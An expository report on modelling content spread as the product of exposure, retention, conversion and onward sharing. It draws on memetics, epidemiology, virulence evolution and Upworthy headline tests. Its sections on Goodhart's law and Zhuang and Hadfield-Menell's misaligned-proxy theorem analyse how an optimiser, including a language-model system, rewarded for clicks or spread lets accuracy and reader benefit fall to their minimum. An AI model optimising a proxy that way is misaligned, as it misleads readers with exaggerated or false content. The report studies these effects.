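# Optimising the product of spread factors versus optimising each factor alone

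## How spread divides into four factors

Content spreads when people who receive it from someone else share it again. Between one share and the next, a person has to open the item, stay with it, come to believe it and decide to pass it on, and some people drop out at each step. Only people who complete one step reach the next, so the overall rate of spread is the product of the rates at the four steps. Publishers, advertisers, social platforms and, more recently, developers of language models have tried to raise that product or only some of its factors, which are different tasks.

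### Heylighen's formula

Writing spread as a product is an older idea than the big social platforms. In 1998 Francis Heylighen, in *What makes a meme successful?*, proposed a formula for the fitness of a meme. Richard Dawkins had introduced the word in 1976. Heylighen, who worked at the Free University of Brussels, used it for any pattern of information in one person's memory that another person can copy, which takes in beliefs as well as skills and habits. The fitness F is the number of copies in one generation divided by the number in the generation before:

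F = A × R × E × T

| Term | What it counts | Ceiling | Criteria that favour a meme at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, assimilation | Fraction of encounters after which the meme enters the person's memory | 1 | distinctiveness, novelty, simplicity, coherence, authority, formality, self-justification |
| R, retention | Fraction of assimilated memes that stay in memory | 1 | invariance, controllability, coherence, utility, conformity, self-reinforcement, intolerance of rival memes |
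| E, expression | Times a person who holds the meme expresses it | none | expressivity, proselytism |
| T, transmission | Copies of each expression that reach potential new holders | none | publicity, proselytism |

Assimilation is a single factor that covers noticing a meme, understanding it and accepting it. Heylighen's example of a meme that people understand but do not accept is the claim that little green men from Mars built your car. Retention means remembering the meme. Most people who hear the result of an election in a distant country assimilate it but have forgotten it a week later. Heylighen expects memes to differ most in transmission, since a manuscript can be shredded or printed in thousands of copies.

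A and R are fractions and cannot exceed one, so a meme can grow (F above one) only if E or T is above one. If any term is zero, F is zero, however large the others are.

The criteria in the last column are Heylighen's list of what helps a meme through each stage. Most of the names are self-explanatory, but three need defining. Invariance means that the thing the meme describes keeps recurring, controllability means that this thing responds to what a person does, and proselytism means that the meme includes encouragement to spread it. Heylighen acknowledged that nobody had a method for turning these criteria into values of A, R, E and T. He predicts only that, of two memes alike in all other ways, the one that scores better on a criterion should become more common. This condition is hard to meet because a change in wording usually affects several criteria at once. On a later web page, Principia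 Cybernetica Web's *Memetic Selection Criteria*, he calls the criteria "sometimes contradictory". Informal wording, for instance, is easier to take in than formal wording but more likely to change the idea as it is copied.

### The four factors used here

Heylighen's stages work better for a theory of culture than for a website, which can't observe what people remember. The four factors below divide the same cycle at points that a log file or a survey can at least roughly measure. They reuse some of his letters with different meanings, so from here on E, T and R have only the meanings given in this table and the formula beneath it.

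| Factor | What it counts | Where it sits in Heylighen's loop | Usual metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (E) | People who open the item for each time somebody shares it | transmission, plus the noticing part of assimilation | clicks |
| Retention (K) | Fraction of those who open the item who stay to the end | roughly the understanding part of assimilation | dwell time (time spent with the item after opening it) |
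| Conversion (C) | Fraction of those who stay who come to accept what the item says | the acceptance part of assimilation | measured belief change |
| Onward transmission (T) | Average number of times each person who accepts the item shares it | memory and expression together | share counts |

Their product is the reproduction number:

R = E × K × C × T

R is the number of new shares that each share produces. Its units are shares per share because it is the product of the number of people who open each share, two fractions, and the number of new shares per person who accepts.

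Heylighen's retention means remembering, whereas K is about staying on the page. Memory is part of T here, because a person who has forgotten a claim does not pass it on. His assimilation includes acceptance, which is the separate factor C here. If his assimilation, A, is the product of a noticing rate, an understanding rate and an acceptance rate, then E is his transmission times the noticing rate, K × C covers understanding and acceptance, and T is his retention times his expression. The product of all four factors is then his F. F is counted from meme to meme and R is counted from share to share, but the product over a full loop is the same from any starting point. K is the least exact match, since a person who reads to the end without understanding a word passes K and fails at C.

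The formula also assumes that people open, finish and accept an item before sharing it, but many people share things they have not read.

An invented item makes the arithmetic concrete. Suppose each share leads 20 people to open an article (E = 20), half of them finish it (K = 0.5), one finisher in ten comes to accept its claim (C = 0.1), and each person who accepts it shares it 0.8 times on average (T = 0.8). Of the 20 people, 10 finish and 1 is convinced, and that one person produces 0.8 new shares. So

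R = 20 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.8

Only E is above one in this example, and the item would have no hope without it.

### Why one is the dividing line

Epidemiologists call the same quantity for disease the basic reproduction number. It is the average number of new cases that one case causes in a population where everybody is still susceptible, and they too split it into factors. *Sensitivity analysis of the infection transmissibility in the UK*, for example, expresses it as the chance of infection per contact, times the rate of contact, times the duration of infectiousness. A value of one means what *Why the Spectral Radius?* calls "exact replacement", where each case causes one new case and the outbreak neither grows nor shrinks.

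If the article above starts with 100 shares and R = 0.8, those shares produce 80 more, which produce 64, then about 51, and so on towards zero. The total is 500, or five for each original share, counting the original. The average total per original share is 1/(1 − R), the formula that *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* uses for outbreaks of new pathogens below the threshold. This total rises steeply near the threshold, from ten at R = 0.9 to twenty at R = 0.95. R therefore matters to an optimiser even for content that will never go viral.

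When R is above one, the average number of shares grows with every generation. At R = 1.2, the 100 shares become about 620 in the tenth generation. A particular item can still die out by chance. Under the simple formula in the same paper, the probability of this is 1/R for a single start, which is about 83% at R = 1.2, and about 16% for ten independent starts. Growth also ends eventually, because an item runs out of people who have not seen it. *What Stops Social Epidemics?* (2011) tracked stories on Digg, a site where users voted for links, and split each voter's effect into the number of new people the vote exposed and the votes per new person exposed. The number of new people exposed per vote fell steadily as a story spread. R is therefore best read as a property of an item in a given audience at a given time, and E is the factor most likely to fall later on.

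Measured values of R tend to be below one. In *Branching process descriptions of information cascades on Twitter*, Gleeson, Onaga and colleagues (2020) reconstructed trees of retweets and counted how many retweets each retweet led to. They got 0.90 for a set of links from October 2010 and 0.46 for tweets about the 2015 Irish referendum on same-sex marriage. In both sets the number held roughly steady over many generations, which justifies describing a cascade with a single R. The 0.90 is probably too high for ordinary links, since the sampling favoured links that had already spread widely.

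The same result can come from very different factors. Cheng, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), in *Do Diffusion Protocols Govern Cascade Growth?*, studied 98 of the largest cascades on Facebook. Chains in which people nominated named friends, as in the Ice Bucket Challenge, had about 6 exposures for every person who joined in, while frames that people put round their profile pictures had 160. Yet in both cases, participants who recruited anybody brought in about 1.8 others each, so a higher rate of joining made up for a smaller audience. The 1.8 cannot be compared with the threshold of one, because it excludes participants who recruited nobody. Counted over everyone, a finished cascade always averages slightly under one recruit per participant. All 98 cascades were successes, so they cannot show how often trading one factor for another fails.

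Researchers dispute how far, if at all, social spread resembles infection, as Brooks and Porter (2024) note in *An "opinion reproduction number" for infodemics in a bounded-confidence content-spreading process*, where they derive a threshold at R = 1 for content spreading on networks. In their model, a person shares an item whenever its position is close enough to their own opinion, so acceptance and sharing are a single event. Keeping C and T separate allows for people who are convinced but don't share, which is presumably how most people behave most of the time. Counting the shares that each share leads to doesn't depend on the analogy with disease, only on one share leading to others.

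### A factor and its metric

People pay for dashboard metrics, not for E, K, C or T directly, and each metric can rise while the factor it is meant to measure stays the same or falls.

E counts only people, but a click log records anything that follows a link. Bots and AI agents made about 26.5% of the traffic on more than 75,000 sites in the year to June 2026, according to figures from the security firm DataDome in Help Net Security's *Nearly two-thirds of tested websites fail every bot test* (2026). DataDome sells bot protection to those sites, so the figure may not hold for the web at large, but publishers do have to deal with the problem. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025), a case study of a news app, excluded every user with more than 13 logged events a minute before calculating what fraction of the articles seen were clicked.

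Dwell time has a different flaw because, as *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) points out, longer videos allow more watch time. A viewer who gives up halfway through a ten-minute video adds five minutes to the total but nothing to K, while one who finishes a one-minute clip adds only a minute but counts fully towards K.

Researchers usually measure belief change by asking people how much they agree with a claim before and after they read something. If every reader moves from 30 to 35 on a 100-point scale, the average rises by five points, but nobody has come to accept the claim, so C is still zero. People may also tell researchers what they think the researchers want to hear.

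Share counts are the easiest to buy, and buying them doesn't require convincing anyone of anything. In autumn 2022 the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga spent €168 on fake engagement across six platforms and received 15,785 views, 6,560 likes and 3,739 shares, according to its report *Social Media Manipulation 2022/2023*. Even genuine share counts mislead about T, because they are totals. If twice as many people open the article and nothing else changes, shares double but T stays the same.

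This kind of failure is usually called Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once somebody optimises the measure. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) sorts the outcomes by what happens to the goal as the measure rises. In the weak form, the goal levels off below its maximum, as E does when the extra clicks come from bots. In the strong form, the goal falls to its minimum. For example, padding a video until nobody finishes it could increase watch time while K drops to zero.

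### What an optimiser is paid for

Even with perfect metrics, a second gap would remain between one factor and the product. An optimiser here is any person, system or training process that selects or alters content to raise a score. A single-factor optimiser is rewarded for raising one spread factor, and a product optimiser for raising R as a whole. The difference matters because the same edit can push two factors in opposite directions. For example, a headline that promises more than the article contains may raise E and lower K. The loss in K doesn't affect the reward of an optimiser for E alone, but a product optimiser would have to weigh it against the gain in E. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) describes a language model that predicts which headline readers will click, and states that its objective is narrow in this way: "we predict clicks, not reader benefit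 or quality".

Over many edits, each objective should leave recognisable features on the content, called its content signature. How does content differ when the optimiser is rewarded for R rather than for only one of clicks, time, shares or changed minds?

Accuracy is not one of the four factors or one of Heylighen's criteria. *Memetics of Quantum Mechanical Interpretations* calls the accuracy of memes "irrelevant for their survival", which seems too strong. A true claim may fit better with what readers already know, or prove useful when they act on it, and coherence and utility are both among Heylighen's criteria. But accuracy can affect R only by changing E, K, C or T, and it may lower them as easily as raise them. For example, a correction that makes a story duller reduces its exposure. An optimiser rewarded for spread therefore has no reason to keep content accurate where accuracy doesn't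 increase R.

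## What an optimiser of the product does

A product optimiser has to weigh gains in one factor against losses in another, which is easiest in logarithms. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so

ln R = ln E + ln K + ln C + ln T

An edit that multiplies the four factors by e, k, c and t multiplies R by e × k × c × t. R rises if that number is above one, or equivalently if

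ln e + ln k + ln c + ln t > 0

This is the log-additive trade-off, and a product optimiser accepts every edit that satisfies it.

Suppose a new headline multiplies E by 1.5 but makes some readers feel misled, which multiplies C by 0.7. The logarithms, +0.405 and −0.357, sum to +0.049, so R rises by 5% (1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05) and a product optimiser keeps the headline. Now suppose the readers who are still convinced also share a little less, which multiplies T by 0.9. The sum becomes −0.057, so R falls by 5.5% (1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945) and the product optimiser returns to the old headline. An optimiser of clicks keeps the new headline in both cases because E is 50% higher.

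Only proportional changes in the factors matter under this rule. A 30% loss in C lowers R by 30%, whether C was 0.9 or 0.01. Equal percentage gains and losses don't cancel. For example, a 30% gain in one factor and a 30% loss in another lower R by 9%. A 50% gain in E can offset a loss of at most one third elsewhere, and a doubling can offset a halving.

The results of the two kinds of optimiser differ more as edits accumulate. Suppose ten successive edits each multiply E by 1.1 and C by 0.85. A click optimiser accepts all ten and ends with 2.6 times as many clicks, a fifth of the original conversion rate and about half the original R. A product optimiser rejects all ten because each would lower R.

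Optimising R directly is harder in practice, because shares are rarer than clicks and arrive later. In the previous section's invented article, each share led to 20 people opening the item but only 0.8 new shares. If these events are roughly independent, measuring R to a given percentage precision takes about 25 times as much traffic as measuring E. A publisher who understands the trade-off may still test headlines on clicks because the results come sooner.

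### Where to put the effort

Often the choice is about time instead of a finished edit. A publisher has a fixed number of hours to divide between headlines (E), readable prose (K), evidence (C) and reasons to pass the item on (T). Call the hours x_E, x_K, x_C and x_T, and suppose that each factor rises with its own hours, with diminishing returns. Moving an hour from prose to evidence increases R if C gains a larger percentage than K loses. Such moves stop paying when the last hour spent on each factor brings the same percentage gain:

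(dE/dx_E)/E = (dK/dx_K)/K = (dC/dx_C)/C = (dT/dx_T)/T

Under the effort rule, a factor gets no hours if its first hour would bring a smaller percentage gain than the last hour spent on each of the others.

The common advice to work on the weakest factor is sound under this rule if the same effort would raise any factor by the same absolute amount, because that increase raises R most when it is made to the smallest factor. The invented article had E = 20, K = 0.5, C = 0.1 and T = 0.8, for an R of 0.8. Raising C from 0.1 to 0.2 takes R to 1.6, whereas raising K from 0.5 to 0.6 takes it only to 0.96.

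| What one unit of effort does to a factor | R if spent on C (from 0.1) | R if spent on K (from 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| adds 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.96 |
| adds 10% of its present value | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| wins back a tenth of the people lost at that step | 1.52 | 0.88 |

Improving the weakest factor raises the product most when equal absolute gains take the same effort, but the choice of factor makes no difference when equal percentage gains do. The last row of the table is perhaps the most realistic case for the advice, since 90% of finishers are unconvinced and there are far more people to win over at that step. This assumes that they are as easy to win over as the people who stopped reading, which is probably false if C is low because the claim is hard to believe.

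Comparing absolute gains also makes little sense for E, which is a number of people and can exceed one. Adding 0.1 to an E of 20 raises R from 0.8 to 0.804.

A third possibility is that each factor is a power of the hours spent on it, as in E = a × x_E^p. The percentage gain from one more hour is then proportional to p/x_E, and the effort rule holds only if the hours are in proportion to the exponents. With exponents of 0.6 for E, 0.1 for K, 0.2 for C and 0.1 for T, a publisher with 40 hours should spend 24 on exposure, 4 on retention, 8 on conversion and 4 on onward transmission. The split depends on the exponents and not on how weak each factor is at the start, because the constant a drops out. The publisher can estimate an exponent by experiment, since it is roughly the percentage by which the factor rises when the hours spent on it rise by 1%.

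An optimiser of clicks would spend all 40 hours on the headline. With these exponents, that produces 36% more clicks than the balanced plan, but the other three factors fall to zero. Neglecting these factors in a real article would lower them, but not to zero.

### How sensational should the item be?

One decision often changes several factors at once, and an optimiser has to choose how large a change to make. Let s measure how sensational an item is, from 0 (plain) to 1 (as lurid as possible). Suppose that, relative to the plain version, exposure is multiplied by 1 + 2s and conversion by 1 − s, while K and T stay constant.

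| s | E = 1 + 2s | C = 1 − s | E × C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.125 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

An optimiser of clicks chooses s = 1, which triples the audience but convinces nobody, so the product is zero. An optimiser of belief chooses s = 0. The product is 1 + s − 2s², which peaks at s = 0.25, where its slope, 1 − 4s, is zero. A product optimiser therefore makes the item somewhat sensational and gains 12.5% over the plain version. Up to that point, each step raises E by a larger percentage than it lowers C. Beyond it, each step lowers C by the larger percentage, and at s = 0.5 the product is back to its value for the plain version.

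The exact optimum depends on the invented slopes. If exposure grew as 1 + as and conversion still fell in a straight line to zero, the best s would be (a − 1)/(2a), or zero when a is one or less. For a = 5 the best s is 0.4, and it stays below 0.5 however strongly the audience is drawn to lurid headlines.

A second factor that falls as sensationalism rises can remove the incentive altogether. If retention also fell as 1 − s, because people who feel tricked close the page, the product would be (1 + 2s)(1 − s)² and its maximum would be at s = 0. The kind of content a product optimiser favours is therefore hard to predict from any single pair of factors. If sensationalism raised conversion as well as exposure, all three optimisers would choose s = 1. Only measurement can show whether raising one real factor lowers another.

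### An older case: virulence

Biologists have studied a similar optimum in parasites since at least the early 1980s. Anderson and May (1982), in *Coevolution of hosts and parasites*, objected that most textbooks of the time claimed, without support, that successful parasites evolve to be harmless to their hosts. The usual measure of a parasite's success is its basic reproduction number R₀, which Kun, Hubai and colleagues (2023), in *Do pathogens always evolve to be less virulent?*, write, up to a constant, as

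R₀ ∝ β(δ) / (δ + γ(δ))

Here β is the transmission rate, γ is the recovery rate, and δ is virulence, the extra death rate the infection causes. Infections end through death or recovery, so their average length is 1/(δ + γ).

If β and γ had nothing to do with δ, selection would push virulence down to zero and the textbooks would be right. But a parasite that multiplies faster inside its host may infect others more easily, or take the host longer to clear, as well as kill more often. Virulence then plays the part that s played above, since it raises one factor and lowers another. At an optimum between the extremes, a little more virulence raises the transmission rate by the same percentage as it shortens the infection:

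β′/β = (1 + γ′) / (δ + γ)

where β′ and γ′ are the slopes of β and γ as δ changes. This has the same form as the effort rule.

Such an optimum exists only for some relationships between virulence, transmission and recovery. Kun and colleagues note that if transmission is proportional to virulence and recovery is independent of virulence, virulence evolves to be as high as possible. But if transmission has diminishing returns, for example if β grows as the square root of δ while γ is constant, R₀ is highest at δ = γ, where half of all infections end in death.

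Anderson and May's original analysis held the transmission rate (β) constant, as Mackinnon, Gandon and Read (2008) point out in *Virulence evolution in response to vaccination*, although people often describe the result as a trade-off between virulence and transmission rate. The data came from myxoma, a virus released to control rabbits. Its more virulent strains produced longer infections in rabbits that survived, but fewer rabbits survived. With β constant, R₀ is highest where infections last longest on average, which is where one more unit of death rate removes one unit of recovery rate (γ′ = −1). *Virus shedding kinetics and unconventional virulence tradeoffs* gives the same account and adds that evidence for a trade-off with the transmission rate came later.

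Myxoma is still the best-known case. When the virus reached the rabbits of Australia and France in the 1950s, it killed more than 99% of those it infected, according to Bull and Lauring (2014), in *Theory and Empiricism in Virulence Evolution*. After about a decade, strains of intermediate virulence were the most common in Australia. Gupta (2024), in *Darwin review*, cites laboratory studies that found even milder forms were possible, and suggests that the intermediate strains spread better because their sores helped carry the virus to new rabbits. This is good evidence for an optimum between the extremes, although the rabbits later became more resistant and newer variants of the virus became better at suppressing their immune systems.

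Evidence from other parasites is weaker. Mackinnon and colleagues found that more virulent clones of a mouse malaria infected more mosquitoes and persisted longer. The drawback of virulence was less clear, since the host's death reduced the parasite's total output of transmissible forms in one experiment but not in a similar one. Kun and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which the relation between virulence and transmission was based on only nine studies and was not statistically significant.

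Bull and Lauring raise a more basic problem. Many common human viruses kill between 0.1% and 1% of the people they infect. At such low death rates, a slightly more virulent strain would infect its hosts for almost as long, so transmission should keep rising until deaths shorten infections appreciably. It hasn't, which suggests that something else, such as the immune response, limits these viruses. Virulence may also reduce spread at a stage that the formula leaves out. Silva and Koella (2025), in *Virulence Evolution*, found that more virulent lines of a mosquito parasite survived less well between hosts.

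Natural selection does not reliably maximise R₀ either. *Beyond R0 maximisation* (2018) states that selection rarely does so in the long run outside simple models. Gupta describes one way it can fail. If two strains infect the same host, the more virulent one may displace the milder one even though the milder one spreads better between hosts. Headlines that compete for a single click on the same screen are in a rather similar position, and the one that wins the click may have the lower R.

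### When accuracy survives

The log-additive rule applies to accuracy as well. If a measures how accurate an item is, a product optimiser makes it more accurate as long as

d(ln E)/da + d(ln K)/da + d(ln C)/da + d(ln T)/da > 0

and makes it less accurate if the sum is negative.

Suppose an editor corrects an exaggerated figure. The duller number multiplies E by 0.85, but readers find the item more credible, which multiplies C by 1.1, and they are less afraid of embarrassing themselves by sharing it, which multiplies T by 1.1. Together these changes multiply the product by about 1.03, so an optimiser of the product keeps the correction. If readers don't mind sharing dubious figures, T doesn't change, the product is multiplied by 0.935, and the optimiser restores the exaggeration. In both cases, an optimiser of clicks alone would restore the exaggeration and an optimiser of belief alone would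 keep the correction.

So an optimiser can keep a correction for one audience and drop the same correction for another. C depends heavily on accuracy when the readers are specialists who would spot the error, but not when they have no way of checking the figure. Timing also matters, because an error that people discover a week after sharing the item has no effect on that item's R. It may reduce the number of people who open the publisher's next item, but an optimiser that scores each item separately doesn't count that loss.

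When accuracy takes work, even a positive sum may not be enough to justify it. A product optimiser will spend two hours checking a figure only if doing so raises R by at least as large a percentage as two more hours on the headline would. An item can therefore be inaccurate even though nobody gained from the error itself.

### What happens to whatever the objective omits

The case in which accuracy has a cost but no effect on the score falls under a more general result. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a machine that optimises a proxy, meaning an objective that mentions only some of them. The model makes four main assumptions:

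- The person's utility rises with every attribute.
- Every attribute uses up a shared, limited resource, so more of one eventually means less of another.
- Each attribute has a lower bound.
- The proxy rises with each attribute it mentions and ignores the rest.

Their first theorem is that if the optimisation settles at some state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound in that state. Suppose an omitted attribute were above its minimum. Lowering it slightly would free some of the resource, which the machine could use to raise an attribute in the proxy. This would increase the proxy's value, so the optimisation could not have settled.

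The sensationalism example is a case of this theorem. Since E = 1 + 2s and C = 1 − s, E + 2C = 3, which works as a shared budget. A click optimiser omits C, so C falls to its lower bound of zero. Because R is a product that includes C, R is then also zero, however many extra clicks there are.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that an omitted attribute at its minimum need not be a disaster. Their second theorem identifies when it is. For any level of utility, there is a set of achievable states that are at least that good. If this set is always closed and bounded, which roughly means that going too far in any direction is either impossible or bad, then optimising any incomplete proxy eventually takes utility below any given level, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The converse also holds. One sufficient condition is, roughly, that each attribute adds less and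 less utility for the resources it uses as it grows.

Their illustration is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. Suppose a site starts at 3, 3, 6.4 and 6.4, a total of 18.8. Moving resources towards the first two attributes initially raises the total, to 20 when all four are at 5, so someone who checked the site early would conclude that the proxy was working. If the optimiser carries on and no attribute can go below zero, the site ends with about 7.1 in each of the first two and nothing in the others, a total of 14.1.

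An optimiser rewarded for R has an objective made up of four factors that don't include accuracy, so the theorem predicts that accuracy falls to its minimum, but two of the theorem's assumptions are doubtful here. The first is that giving up accuracy always frees something useful, such as hours, words or room for a better story. Sometimes it doesn't, as when the true figure is also the striking one. The second is that the omitted attribute has no effect on the score, whereas readers who notice errors lower C and T. When they notice, accuracy is partly included in the objective, and the log-additive rule determines what happens to it. The prediction is therefore strongest for errors that save work and that readers can't detect.

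The second theorem carries over less easily. Accuracy has a floor, since an item can't be less accurate than entirely false. But the harm an entirely false item does depends on its subject, and a false cancer treatment does much more harm than a false celebrity romance.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two ways to avoid the loss. The first is to hold the omitted attributes constant while optimising the rest. For content, that would mean forbidding any edit that makes the item less accurate and letting the optimiser choose freely among the others. The second is to keep revising the proxy so that it always contains the attributes that matter most at the time. This works only if the optimiser wastes nothing and moves slowly compared with the person revising the proxy. Combining the two remedies leads to the best achievable state, in which every attribute yields the same extra utility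 per unit of resource, as in the effort rule. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites their paper for a third remedy, limiting how hard the system optimises. In the recommender example, that would mean stopping at 20, but this point is hard to identify because the proxy leaves out two of the four attributes.

### Total reach and the seed

A publisher usually cares about total reach, which depends on the seed as well as on R. The seed is the first group of shares or readers, which the publisher gets through advertising, a mailing list or a front page. By the formula in the previous section, N seed shares lead to N/(1 − R) shares in total while R is below one. With a seed of 10,000 people and an R of 0.5, an advertisement reaches 20,000. In *Viral Marketing for the Real World*, Watts and Peretti (2007) based an advertising strategy on this formula and called it big-seed marketing.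 They argued that companies should combine a large paid audience with easy ways to share instead of hoping for an R above one.

A small gain in R increases the total far more when R is already high. At R = 0.8, a 10% gain takes R to 0.88 and the total from 5N to 8.3N, an increase of 67%. A 10% larger seed would add only 10%. At R = 0.4, a 10% gain in R adds just 7%. The break-even point for small changes is R = 0.5. Below it, a publisher does better to enlarge the seed by 1% than to raise R by 1%, if both cost the same.

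This complicates the log-additive rule, because a headline can affect the seed too. Count readers instead of shares, and suppose that the same headline appears on the publisher's front page and on every shared link. A new headline multiplies the number of people who open the item by 1.5 in both places and multiplies C by 0.6, so R falls to 0.9 of its old value and the log-additive rule rejects it. For total readers the verdict depends on where R started:

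| R before | R after | Total readers per original seed reader, before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 1.25 | 1.83 | +46% |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 5.0 | 5.36 | +7% |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 10.0 | 7.9 | −21% |

When R is low, nearly all readers come from the seed, so a publisher who wants as many readers as possible behaves much like an optimiser of clicks. Such a publisher has much reason to protect C only when an item already spreads well. A publisher who wants people to believe the item would count convinced readers instead, and would reject the headline in all three cases.

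Watts, Peretti and Frumin (2016), in the longer *Viral Marketing for the Real World*, list the results of real campaigns. Seven advertisements on the Huffington Post, a news site, had values of R between 0.51 and 0.97 and received between 2 and 35 times as many views as the advertiser had paid for. These figures can't confirm the formula, because each R in the table equals 1 − seed/total, which is the same formula rearranged.

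### A new headline brings different readers

C depends on the audience as well as the content, although this report has so far treated each factor as a property of the content. C is an average over the people who reach the end, and a new headline changes who those people are, so C can fall even though the text is exactly the same.

Suppose an article about soil has two kinds of reader, and everyone who opens it finishes it. Gardeners accept its claim 40% of the time, and curious passers-by 5% of the time. A plain headline brings in 8 gardeners and 2 passers-by per share, while a livelier one brings in 8 gardeners and 12 passers-by.

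| Headline | Gardeners | Passers-by | E | Convinced per share | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain | 8 | 2 | 10 | 3.3 | 0.33 |
| lively | 8 | 12 | 20 | 3.8 | 0.19 |
| lively, but puts off gardeners | 4 | 16 | 20 | 2.4 | 0.12 |
| gardeners only | 8 | 0 | 8 | 3.2 | 0.40 |

The lively headline raises E × C, the number of people convinced per share, by 15%. Every gardener is as likely to be convinced as before, and the extra passers-by add a few more believers. But C falls by 42%, and an editor who looked only at C might conclude that the headline had damaged the article's credibility. If the headline also puts off half the gardeners, the number of people convinced falls by 27%. E doubles in both cases, so clicks alone can't distinguish them.

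An optimiser of belief can exploit the same effect. A headline that attracts only gardeners raises C to 0.40 without any change to the article, although slightly fewer people are convinced than with the plain headline. Turning away readers who are hard to convince is probably easier than writing a more convincing article.

The log-additive rule still works in this example if the optimiser measures all the factors on the people who arrive. It fails if someone measures C under the old headline and assumes it will be the same under the new one. For the same reason, an experiment that shows a text to randomly chosen people measures how convincing the text is to people in general, which may be quite different from C among those who would have chosen to open it.

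The audience can also change from one generation of sharing to the next. Watts and colleagues warned that people who join at different stages may behave differently, and their own counts support this. Procter & Gamble sent a campaign for a cold-water detergent to about 961,000 people, who brought in about 35,000 more, or 0.036 each. Those recruits brought in 0.14 each, the next group 0.19 and the one after that 0.21. The rise was milder for a gun-control petition, from 0.47 new participants per person in the seed to 0.69 two steps later. Presumably people who join a detergent campaign at a friend's suggestion are more interested in it than the average person on a company's mailing list. The detergent campaign's overall R of 0.041 reflects almost entirely the behaviour of the people on the list, so it is a poor guide to how the campaign would have spread among people like those who joined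 later.

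## Optimising for clicks: headline testing since 2012

Readers decide whether to click from a headline, an image and sometimes a line or two of summary, so the rest of the article can't affect the decision. By the effort rule, an optimiser of clicks therefore spends all its time on the headline and image, and uses whichever text takes the least effort to produce.

A headline also has to leave something out, because readers who already know the whole story don't need to click. But it must reveal enough for them to judge whether the story would interest them. Suppose a headline reveals a fraction h of the story, the chance that a reader recognises the subject as interesting is h, and the appeal of the missing part is 1 − h. Clicks are then proportional to h(1 − h), which is zero at both ends and highest at h = 0.5. If readers can recognise an interesting subject from very little, so that the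 chance is √h, the best h falls to one third. These functions are invented, but the peak lies between the extremes whenever one term rises from zero and the other falls to zero. Journalists use the term "curiosity-gap headline" for one that deliberately withholds the main point.

Accuracy affects clicks only where readers can judge it before they click. Readers who know the subject may skip an absurd claim, but nobody can tell from a headline alone whether the article delivers what the headline promises. Optimising for clicks should therefore produce headlines that promise more than their articles deliver, and outright falsehoods should be common only where readers can't recognise them.

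### How a headline test works

In an A/B test, a publisher writes two or more headlines for one article, and software shows each visitor one of them at random. The click-through rate is the number of clicks divided by the number of views. Because the assignment is random, a large enough difference in click-through rate must come from the headlines. Every headline leads to the same article, which makes the comparison fair but also means that nothing after the click can affect the result.

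E is the number of people who see each share times the fraction of them who click. A headline test measures only the fraction.

Upworthy, an American publisher founded in 2012 to spread "stuff that matters", tested every article this way. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021), in *The Upworthy Research Archive*, published the results of all its tests from January 2013 to April 2015. By the end of 2013, Facebook users were sharing Upworthy's articles more often than those of all mainstream American media combined. Its writers repackaged material already online that they thought could be more popular. They also chose material they considered meaningful, so clicks were not their only aim.

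One early success was a video originally captioned "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family". Upworthy changed the caption to "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got", and the video attracted 17 million views, according to *When curiosity gaps backfire* (Aubin Le Quéré and Matias, 2025). The new caption leaves out the speaker's name and the fact that the video shows a speech.

Editors usually had to propose 25 headlines for a story and tested the most promising four or five, sometimes with different images. During a test, each visitor to an Upworthy page saw one version of the headline and image, in a sidebar or at the foot of an article. Editors followed the clicks on a dashboard, stopped the test when they thought they had seen enough, and normally published the winner across the site, though they could overrule the result.

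The Upworthy archive contains 32,487 tests of 150,817 versions, with 538 million views and 8.2 million clicks. Each version averaged about 3,570 views and 54 clicks. Chance typically moves a count of 54 by about seven in either direction, so the clicks on two average versions had to differ by nearly 40% before an editor could be reasonably sure which was better. Many of the headlines that Upworthy published as winners probably won by chance.

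Some of the tests also had a technical fault. In 2024, Matias, Munger and colleagues reported in *Correction to: The Upworthy Research Archive* that visitors had probably not received headlines at random between 25 June 2013 and 10 January 2014. The likely cause was a web cache, which stores copies of pages to cope with heavy traffic and seems to have served one version at a time to everybody. Headlines shown at different times of day would then have had different audiences, so a difference in clicks might have had nothing to do with wording. The fault may have affected 7,004 tests, 22% of the total, and they advise researchers to leave these out. The archive's team worked with the researchers behind six earlier peer-reviewed studies and states that the fault did not materially affect those studies' findings.

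### Which words won clicks

Pooling thousands of tests removes most of the noise. In *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023), Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues used a standard psychological dictionary to count positive and negative words in 53,699 headlines from 12,448 of the tests. They registered their hypotheses before they received the data. In a headline of average length (15 words), each additional negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3% and each additional positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

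These percentages are relative to an average click-through rate of 1.39%, so one more negative word added roughly three clicks per 10,000 views. A headline one standard deviation longer than average got about 4% more clicks, while a one-standard-deviation increase in the share of negative words brought 1.5% more. A one-standard-deviation increase in the complexity of the wording lowered clicks by 0.4%, but this effect was indistinguishable from zero in a second version of the analysis.

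*Reading dies in complexity* provides better evidence for simple wording. It analysed 7,371 headline tests that the *Washington Post* ran between March 2021 and December 2022, and concluded that online readers prefer simple writing. Simple headlines don't have to be short, since long ones did well at Upworthy.

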